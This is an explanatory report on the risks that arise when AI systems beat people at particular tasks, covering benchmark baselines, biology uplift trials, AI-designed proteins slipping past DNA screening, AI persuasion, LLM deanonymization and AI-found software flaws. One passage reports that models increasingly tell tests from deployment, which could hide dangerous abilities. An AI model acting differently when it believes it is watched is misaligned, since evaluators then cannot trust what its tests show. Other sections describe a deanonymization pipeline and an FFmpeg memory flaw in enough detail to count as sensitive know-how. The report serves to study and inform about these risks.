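# Risks that arise when AI systems outperform humans at specific tasks

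## What outperforming humans at a task means, and where it has happened

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have outperformed people at particular tasks for decades, though a system that does so need not match people at anything else. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and later programs overtook the best human players of Go and shogi. More recently, large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text, have scored higher than specialists on some examinations and science questions.

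The risks arise because many safeguards in medicine, finance, war and research depend on human limits. People act slowly, few have the skill to do serious harm, and one expert can usually check another's work. An AI system that outperforms people at a single task can remove one of these limits, even if it is not generally intelligent.

### The comparison group

The word "superhuman" has no settled meaning. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term, and the researcher David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, uses "superhuman" only for results far better than those of the top humans. A usable definition is that a system is superhuman at a task if it scores above a stated group of people on that task, under stated conditions. The group may be the median person, trained specialists, or the best team working with the best tools, and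 a system can easily beat the median person while falling well short of the team. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its researcher Noam Brown wrote that the model surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Nobody can check such a claim unless it specifies the domain and the group of people.

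How much hangs on the choice of people is clearest in Atari video games, a standard testing ground for game-playing programs. Researchers usually report a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{program} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

Atari-playing programs are usually scored on a scale where random button-pressing earns 0% and a human reference player earns 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put human world records on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400% across the games. Rainbow, a strong program of the period, had a median of 200%. Rainbow therefore outperformed the usual reference player, whom the paper describes as a beginner, but scored far below the record holders.

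A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same task as the AI system. Baselines vary considerably in quality. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined tests of language understanding and found flaws that favoured the systems or otherwise made the comparison unfair. It concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance by the language models of the time, but that nobody could claim the opposite either without properly run experiments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, lists what developers should disclose about a baseline: the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, and any important difference between their test and the AI system's.

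The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* meets part of that standard. The institute, a government body, has private sets of open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 questions. People with doctorates or equivalent professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models released up to October 2025 exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60%. If the 60% is relative to the experts' score, the best biology result is about 61% (0.38 × 1.6), so a model can score far higher than experts and still miss nearly 40% of the marks.

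Whether a system outperforms humans depends as much on the test conditions as on which people it is compared with. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, or fixed set of test problems, that places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of them. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that one model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a setup that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. In the higher-scoring run, it also used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. People remember what they have just tried, so the 99.9% setup is arguably fairer for comparing the model with humans, though the standard setup is fairer for comparing rival models.

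### Averages, worst cases and results in use

Nearly all published comparisons measure average performance, the mean score over a sample of cases. Worst-case performance is the score on the cases the system handles worst, including any that an opponent picks. Suppose a program misreads 1 scan in 100 and radiologists misread 3 in 100. The program is better on average, but if all its errors fall on one rare tumour that any radiologist would spot, patients with that tumour are worse off, which the average does not show. Opponents can also exploit such weaknesses, as when an amateur defeated Go programs stronger than any professional by steering them into positions they misjudged.

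A good test score may also fail to carry over into use. Bar examinations predict something about human lawyers because people who pass them tend to have other abilities. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* points out that a language model may pass without those abilities, so the examination is probably not a valid measure of them in a machine. Similarly, The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* gathers studies in which AI assistance speeds up individual tasks, including an early trial in which programmers finished a defined piece of coding 55.8% faster, but gains across whole companies remain muted, partly because staff spend some of the saved time checking the output. These studies measure people with AI help rather than AI against people, but in both cases good results on a task may not carry over to wider use.

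A test result is also weaker evidence of how a recent model will behave in use than it would be for a chess program, because the model may recognize that it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. OpenAI has since reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the safety document quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

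### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and uneven capability

A narrow system is built for a single task or domain. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "domain-specific" superintelligence for systems that vastly surpass people in one area and have no use outside it. Deep Blue played only chess. AlphaZero, a later Google program, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi, which makes it somewhat less narrow.

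A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task and may be superhuman at only a few. Its abilities are typically uneven, or "jagged". Bengio and colleagues describe leading systems that answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count the objects in an image, reason about physical space, or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Newer models still have weak spots, though in different places. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a test covering both factual recall and invented answers, but it scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The commentator thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

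*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that this unevenness is unsurprising because people are uneven too. Evolution shaped humans for tasks that mattered to survival, such as moving about and seeing. Chess did not matter, and humans are bad at it. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards, since a program on an ordinary computer can play far better. Whether or not AI research should give up generality as its goal, as the paper argues, the example has a practical lesson, which is that how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how well a machine will do it. An examiner who sees a young doctor handle a hard case can reasonably assume the doctor can handle easy ones, but cannot assume this of a model that handles the same case.

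### How contests measure superiority

Contests offer the cleanest measurement, because the opponents supply the standard. Chess uses a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Equal players have *d* = 0, which gives E = 1/2. For a lead of 400 points the exponent is −1, so E = 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.909, and the stronger player should take about 91% of the available points. A lead of 800 points gives E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%.

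After each game, a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant that sets the size of the change. A favourite with a 400-point lead gains only 0.09K for a win but drops 0.91K for a loss, so ratings settle where expected and actual scores match on average.

Ratings can also measure ability above the human level. Suppose program A is rated 400 points above the world champion, and program B is 400 points above A. The formula predicts that B would score 99% against the champion, though the two have never played each other. This prediction holds only if games link the programs and humans in one pool of players. A single number also cannot represent a player who beats a stronger opponent by exploiting a particular weakness.

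Manheim builds his argument on this feature of games. He imagines evaluating chess programs in 1970 by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. The method would have worked for decades, but by the late 1990s it would have started to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Ten years later the grades would have been meaningless. Chess programs could still be evaluated because they could play one another, and those games showed that programs took about a decade after Deep Blue to become far better than the best humans. A grandmaster playing against them could not necessarily have told a slightly better program from a vastly better one.

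When human experts grade a task, they can't reliably measure a system that has surpassed them. An answer better than theirs looks like a mistake, or at best earns the same full marks as a good one. In one of Manheim's medical examples, a program detects a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see it, and the answer key counts the detection as an error. Following the patient for a year could reveal the truth, but only if someone does it. An unfamiliar treatment recommended by a program is even harder to assess, because doctors would probably refuse it, and there would then be no outcome to show that the program was right.

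The argument is strongest for such judgements and weaker where something other than expert opinion can settle the matter. Manheim exempts mathematics because proofs can be checked. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the main tool for this, Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013 that reduces the need for mathematicians to recheck their arguments by hand. Accident rates similarly provide a check on self-driving cars, although Manheim notes that they can't show how safely cars that obey the speed limit could drive above it.

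The newest models illustrate the shift away from comparing AI with people. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon a day later, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts such comparisons between models as a substitute when a human comparison would be inappropriate. They rank the models but do not measure how far any model is from the performance of any group of people, and unlike the result of a chess match, they still depend on the test's questions and marking scheme.

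### Where systems stand in late 2026

AI's lead over humans is much smaller in drone racing than in chess, which is an extreme case. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023), an autonomous drone called Swift raced against three champion pilots, winning 15 of 25 races and recording the fastest time. A 60% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of only about 70 points, and a racer evenly matched with its opponents would win 15 or more of 25 races about one time in five. The race times are better evidence of Swift's superiority than the number of wins. Human pilots also kept an advantage after crashes, since they could often fly on and Swift had not been trained to do so. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at an event in Abu Dhabi.

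In medical diagnosis, results that favour AI depend heavily on the test conditions. Nori and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested a Microsoft system on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. With one underlying model, it reached 80% accuracy, against an average of 20% for generalist physicians, who had to work without search engines or AI tools. The study provides little evidence about how the system compares with specialists who can consult reference materials, or about how it performs in routine clinical work.

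Competition mathematics allows a direct comparison between AI systems and human contestants. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems performed at gold-medal level on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold. Research mathematics has no comparable scale, and some early claims turned out to be overstated. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) recounts two of them. OpenAI credited GPT-5 with solving ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found overlooked solutions on the internet. The company Harmonic then announced that its system Aristotle had proved another Erdős problem, and a proof checker confirmed the proof. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that Aristotle had solved the easier of two versions, which was about as hard as a competition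 question.

A much larger result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof, which runs to 17 million lines of Lean code, with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the next day that both the proof and the formal statement of the problem were correct. Checking the statement ruled out the kind of slip that had diminished Aristotle's result.

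It is still hard to say whom Claude outperformed, because the achievement was a joint one. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The only people to compare them with are the mathematicians who had failed to settle the question in more than 160 years.

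Vulnerability discovery, the search for software flaws that an attacker could use, has the least clear human baseline. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute first saw a model complete an expert-level cyber task, meaning one that typically requires more than ten years of human experience. That label describes the task's difficulty and is not a direct comparison with human experts. Later results are more striking but include no human comparison group. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during testing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised relative of Astra, found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser.

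| Task | Human group | Result | Test or deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games (chess) | Top grandmasters | Programs far ahead (Manheim) | Test: match play |
| Drone racing | Three champion pilots | 15 wins in 25 races, and the fastest time (Kaufmann and colleagues) | Test |
| Competition mathematics | Olympiad contestants | Gold-medal level (Bengio and colleagues) | Test |
| Research mathematics | Mathematicians since 1859; no measured baseline | Riemann hypothesis proved by a mathematician with Claude (International Business Times) | Deployment: in-house research |
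| Vulnerability discovery | Practitioners with over ten years' experience, as a grade of difficulty | First expert-level task completed in 2025 (UK AI Security Institute) | Test |
| Vulnerability discovery | None stated | 81 unknown high-severity Firefox flaws (PYMNTS) | Test on real software |
| Medical diagnosis | Generalist physicians without search or AI tools | 80% against 20% on difficult cases (Nori and colleagues) | Test |

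### The conditions on which safeguards depend

A safeguard, such as a law, a procedure or a person with a veto, works only while certain facts about people and machines remain true, five of which matter most. The safeguard's designers often had no reason to write these facts down.

1. Scarce skill: dangerous biological research has required years of training, a barrier that the UK AI Security Institute now considers partly eroded.
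2. A competent checker: a referee can reject a faulty proof only if she can follow it, and the Fields Medal winner James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
3. Time to intervene: an official who can halt a stock exchange prevents little if prices collapse and recover before she reaches the switch.
4. Errors of a familiar kind: a senior doctor who reviews a junior's work looks where juniors usually slip, and may overlook a machine's mistake on a case that no junior would get wrong.
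5. People able to take over: an autopilot that disconnects in a storm leaves the aircraft to its pilots, who need to have kept up their practice in flying by hand.

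## Harms held back by scarce expertise: biology, persuasion and anonymity

Some harms are rare partly because few people know how to cause them. People who can build a virus from its genetic sequence have usually spent years in a university or company laboratory, among supervisors and colleagues who might notice odd behaviour. Governments and employers can therefore focus their checks on a fairly small group of trained people. An AI system that supplies the same skill to anyone who asks bypasses those checks, because its users don't need the training.

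The system doesn't have to outperform the best expert for this to happen. It only has to replace the expert whom the user could not have hired. Researchers therefore try to measure "uplift", the difference between what a person can do with the system and what the same person can do without it. A model's test score against experts is evidence about uplift but does not measure it, and in biology the two have turned out quite differently. (Finding software flaws is also a scarce skill, but defenders can use the same systems to repair them, so it raises separate problems.)

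### Virology on paper

The best-known evidence that models surpass biologists comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. The questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting (working out why an experiment failed and what to change). The test attracted attention because virologists mostly learn these skills through practice. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The same report puts the test at 279 questions, 172 of which require images, while Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* puts it at 322.

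Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with 4 statements (1/2⁴) and 0.1% of the time with 10 (1/2¹⁰). SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, gave portions of it to about three dozen leading virologists, who averaged 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. According to the evaluation organisation METR (2026), OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties. Hindustan Times reports that later models scored 55% to 61%, about level with teams of top virologists.

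The experts' low average mostly reflects hard questions and strict marking. The ban on consulting colleagues also lowered it, since a virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague for help. On this evidence, models outperform a specialist working alone, but it is unclear whether they outperform a team.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people without training could use this ability. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered VCT questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. They scored 5.1% without the models, which is roughly the level of guessing, and 27.7% with them, slightly above the experts' 22.2%. Across eight sets of biology tasks, some allowing up to 13 hours of work, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with the models.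 The headline result, that novices with models were "4.16×" more accurate, is a ratio of odds; the ratio of accuracies is about 3.4.

On most of the tests with available data, the best model alone scored higher than novices using models, so the novices often failed to get the best answer from the system or didn't trust it when they did. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards, but this figure would include anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it. The VCT comparison is based on only ten people, and all the tasks took place on a computer.

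### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with real laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the researchers arranged for them to run without safety classifiers, the filters that block some dangerous requests.

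The researchers had committed in advance to judging the trial by how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* According to Hong and colleagues, respondents predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. They overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much models would help them.

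So few people finished that, even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that a novice with models was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and more than a doubling. Some of the detailed results favoured the models. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in a dish), 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and about six days sooner. A larger share of the group with models also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

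AI systems that outscored virologists on written tests gave novices little help in the laboratory, partly because experts had written the test questions in technical language and included the facts that mattered. A novice in a laboratory must first notice that something is wrong and then describe it. A photograph might help, but 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image.

Novices also have trouble recognizing a bad answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". In the DNA assembly task, participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Such errors compound over a long procedure. If advice is right 80% of the time at each of five steps, and the errors are independent, all five will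 be right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Participants could retry as often as they liked, but retrying helps much less if they can't tell which step went wrong.

Finally, some laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which suggests they needed to see the work done.

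Better models could remove the main obstacle for novices if it was wrong advice, but would not help them much if it was clumsy hands. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and the think-tank RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that newer models from 2026 did better on the same kind of problem. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

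The trial offers some support for this view. Over half of the novices with only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But both analyses come from SecureBio, the organisation behind the VCT, and novices who get better advice may still fail to complete an experiment. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Models of mid-2025 probably gave novices a modest benefit at most, and the benefit from current models is unknown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out a dangerous degree of help.

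### Screening orders for DNA

As another safeguard in biology, companies that make DNA to order use software to compare customers' requests with known proteins of concern. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes this stage as a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical. A novice with an excellent AI adviser would still have to pass this screening.

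The screening also relied, less obviously, on protein design expertise being scarce. Software that looks for known dangerous sequences works well if dangerous orders resemble those sequences. Proteins with noticeably different sequences can sometimes fold into similar shapes and do similar things, but designing one used to take considerable expertise. AI protein design tools now generate candidates in large numbers.

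For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used an openly available AI tool to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins, on a computer only, and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to Heise's *Study*. Thousands passed undetected. The researchers then worked with the industry on patches, and the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to GlobalSpec. It is unclear how many of the undetected variants would have been harmful, because the sequences were predictions and the proteins might not have worked.

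This repair was possible because the safeguard is software run by a limited number of companies, which could update it once someone had shown them the gap. A safeguard that consists of people's inexperience can't be patched in a similar way. The repair also has limits beyond the remaining 3%, because the patched systems still look for altered versions of proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre sees a significant future challenge in predicting which newly designed proteins would be dangerous.

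### Persuasion

Skilled persuaders are also scarce. A charity can employ only so many canvassers, and a fraud gang can find only so many people to write convincingly to its victims. Early AI systems did not ease this limit, since those that faced professional debaters could not match them. Some sceptics expected trained people to stay ahead.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found otherwise in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI system or a person, without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as how much more these ratings moved than those of people who had chatted with an AI about something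 unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The median canvasser had held around 10,000 conversations over their career. In the experiments with members of the public and debaters, no individual's estimated persuasive effect was higher than the AI average.

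The researchers then invited the debaters back and coached them for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

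The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without restrictions and about 12 with them. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, an earlier study by the same group published in *Science* in 2025, similarly found that supplying information was the most effective strategy it tested for a chatbot. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell which partners had been inaccurate.

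Even with a limit on the speed of its replies, AI would end the scarcity of skilled persuaders. The limit would remove the AI's superiority in each conversation, but the restricted AI was still as persuasive as coached champion debaters, and a campaign could run thousands of copies at once.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, though the sums were very small.

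Most of the effect wore off within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation shortly before a vote might therefore matter more than one held months earlier. Repeated conversations could build up a larger effect, but the experiments did not test this.

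The setting also made persuasion easier than usual, because participants were paid to have the conversation, while people outside a study can ignore a message from a stranger. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the results do not show that AI can out-persuade a friend or a family doctor. The experiments also did not cover speech or meetings in person.

There is also a case that AI persuasion improved little during 2026. The policy experiments ran from autumn 2025 into spring 2026, and their estimates did not differ meaningfully between experiments. One reason may be that persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each equal gain requires multiplying the claims again. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. If the pattern continued, another 4 points would take about 114 claims, or about 19 per reply in a six-turn conversation, and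 few people would read them all. The argument is plausible for short text conversations with strangers. It is weaker for systems that remember a person and talk to them every day, and the experiments did not include the models released in the second half of the year.

Several legal rules make more sense if the persuader is a person. British and American election laws generally do not count unpaid volunteers' time as campaign spending, which is reasonable when the number of willing volunteers limits how much they can do. An AI system's running costs would presumably count, but a spending limit restrains persuasion mainly because persuasion is expensive. At the £140 an hour that the researchers paid the canvassers, a ten-minute conversation costs about £23. A limit that allows only a modest number of those conversations could allow a vast number of automated ones.

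Advertising rules work best when a regulator can see the same advertisement that the public saw. An AI can make a different claim to each person in private, so there may be no single text to examine. Fraud law often depends on what a person knew. In England, for example, fraud by false representation requires that the person making a statement knows that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading. That could cover an operator who knows that models make things up, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what the operator knew about messages that a model wrote and the operator never read. Laws could require AI systems to identify themselves, but research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

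### Anonymity

Many people write online under an invented name and assume that nobody will work out who they are, though it has always been possible. Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. A patient investigator could read through years of someone's posts, note a city, an employer and an unusual hobby, and search for a person who matched. But this took hours of skilled work for each account, so investigators saved it for important targets. Lawyers and privacy researchers call this protection "practical obscurity", meaning that the information is available but takes too much work to find.

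Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, showed how much language models reduce the effort of identifying people behind online accounts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had openly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, the researchers gave a description of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong one in 25. In most of the remaining cases, it declined to answer.

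The system correctly identified 67% of the identifiable people (its recall), and 90% of the identifications it made were correct (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so an organisation could investigate 100,000 accounts for $100,000 to $400,000.

To test larger searches, the researchers built a system that works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a user's posts and extracts details that could help to identify them, such as interests and past jobs.
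2. The system turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the accounts with the most similar lists.
3. A model compares the closest candidates and chooses the likeliest match, or none.
4. The system rates its confidence and discards matches below a chosen level.

The researchers used this system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. At 99% precision, it correctly matched 45.1% of the profiles. An adaptation of an older method, once used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings, matched 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from the third step, without which the system matched only 4.4%.

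Results depended heavily on how much people had written. In a harder test, the researchers split each Reddit user's film discussions into two artificial accounts and tried to match the accounts using opinions about films. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both accounts and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

In these tests every person had a matching account somewhere in the pool, which is rarely true in practice. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

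$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi M + (1-\pi)F}$$

Here π is the share of people who have a match, *T* is the recall, *M* is the rate at which the system picks the wrong account for people who have a match, and *F* is the rate at which it picks any account for people who have none. Suppose *T* is 50% and both error rates are 0.5%. If everyone has a match, precision is 99%. If only 1 person in 100 has one, precision drops to 50%, so half the matches the system makes are wrong. An attacker can compensate by accepting only the highest-confidence matches. The researchers estimated that even if only 1 person in 10,000 had a match, their system could keep 90% precision and still find about 9% of those who did.

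Recall is probably lower for people who want to stay hidden than it was in these tests, because the test accounts belonged to people who had linked them to their LinkedIn pages and so weren't being careful, even though the links were later removed. The researchers also tried one set of texts that had really been disguised, interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The agent apparently identified 9 of the 33 scientists it tried, but nobody could fully confirm the matches.

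The study compared the system only with older software, so it does not show that AI is better than a human investigator at identifying people. Lermen and colleagues say the models use the same clues that a skilled investigator would recognize. But AI has lowered the price of identifying people, which is enough to remove the protection they had when it was expensive. A government could try to find out who wrote thousands of critical posts, and a fraudster could learn enough about each victim to write a convincing message. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Heiding and colleagues in which AI agents collected public information about people and wrote deceptive emails that attracted clicks about as often as those by human experts.

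Websites can make such searches harder by limiting how much data anyone can download and by detecting automated collection. AI developers can train models to refuse requests to identify people, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that this will stop a determined attacker, because each step looks like ordinary work. Most of the attack consists of tasks such as summarising a person's interests or ranking a list of profiles by similarity.

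## Software flaws found faster than they can be fixed

AI systems that find software flaws help both attackers and software maintainers. Whether software becomes safer therefore depends largely on how fast maintainers fix the flaws, and people still do most of the checking and fixing.

### The steps from discovery to repair

An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, for example to crash a computer or take control of it, and a patch is the change that repairs the flaw. Much of the software behind the internet is open source, which means that anyone can read and reuse the code. Its maintainers, the people who look after it, are often volunteers. A flaw normally goes through six steps:

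1. Discovery: a researcher finds the flaw by reading the code or running automated tests.
2. Private report: the researcher tells the maintainers and nobody else, so that attackers don't learn of it.
3. Confirmation: the maintainers reproduce the flaw, decide whether an attacker could really use it, and judge how severe it is.
4. Repair: they write a patch and check that it breaks nothing else.
5. Publication: they release the patch, usually with a public advisory that describes the flaw.
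6. Installation: everyone who runs the software tests the patch and installs it.

These steps work well if flaws turn up at the pace of human discovery. Volunteers can confirm reports in their spare time if only a few arrive each month. The customary deadline for publishing flaws also depends on that pace. According to a May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), finders usually publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline pressures slow maintainers and does little harm to prompt ones, unless so many reports arrive that nobody could meet it. Before 2026 the numbers were manageable. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source programs automatically, logged more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in nine years, or about four a day across all the programs it covers.

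That figure comes from Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*, which summarises research by the security company Tuskira. The article also reports that the last step is slow, with companies commonly spending two to six weeks testing a patch to an ordinary software package, and longer if the software runs inside a physical device. A single flaw in ImageMagick, a program for processing images, can reappear in 18 or more packages that other people build from it. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between the private report and the day a company has the patch running.

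### What Claude Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search for software flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer, had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw, and then ran many copies, each starting from a different file. Each copy read the code, guessed at possible flaws and ran the program to check them. A final copy reviewed the reports and discarded trivial ones.

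One of the flaws was in FFmpeg, software that many services use to process video. A video frame can consist of several numbered slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table that records which slice each block of the picture belongs to. Each entry in the table can hold a number from 0 to 65,535, and FFmpeg uses 65,535 to mean "no slice". But FFmpeg doesn't limit the number of slices, so an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 of them. Because the numbering starts at 0, the last slice has the same number as the "no slice" marker. FFmpeg then treats a block that doesn't exist as a real one and writes data outside its allotted memory.

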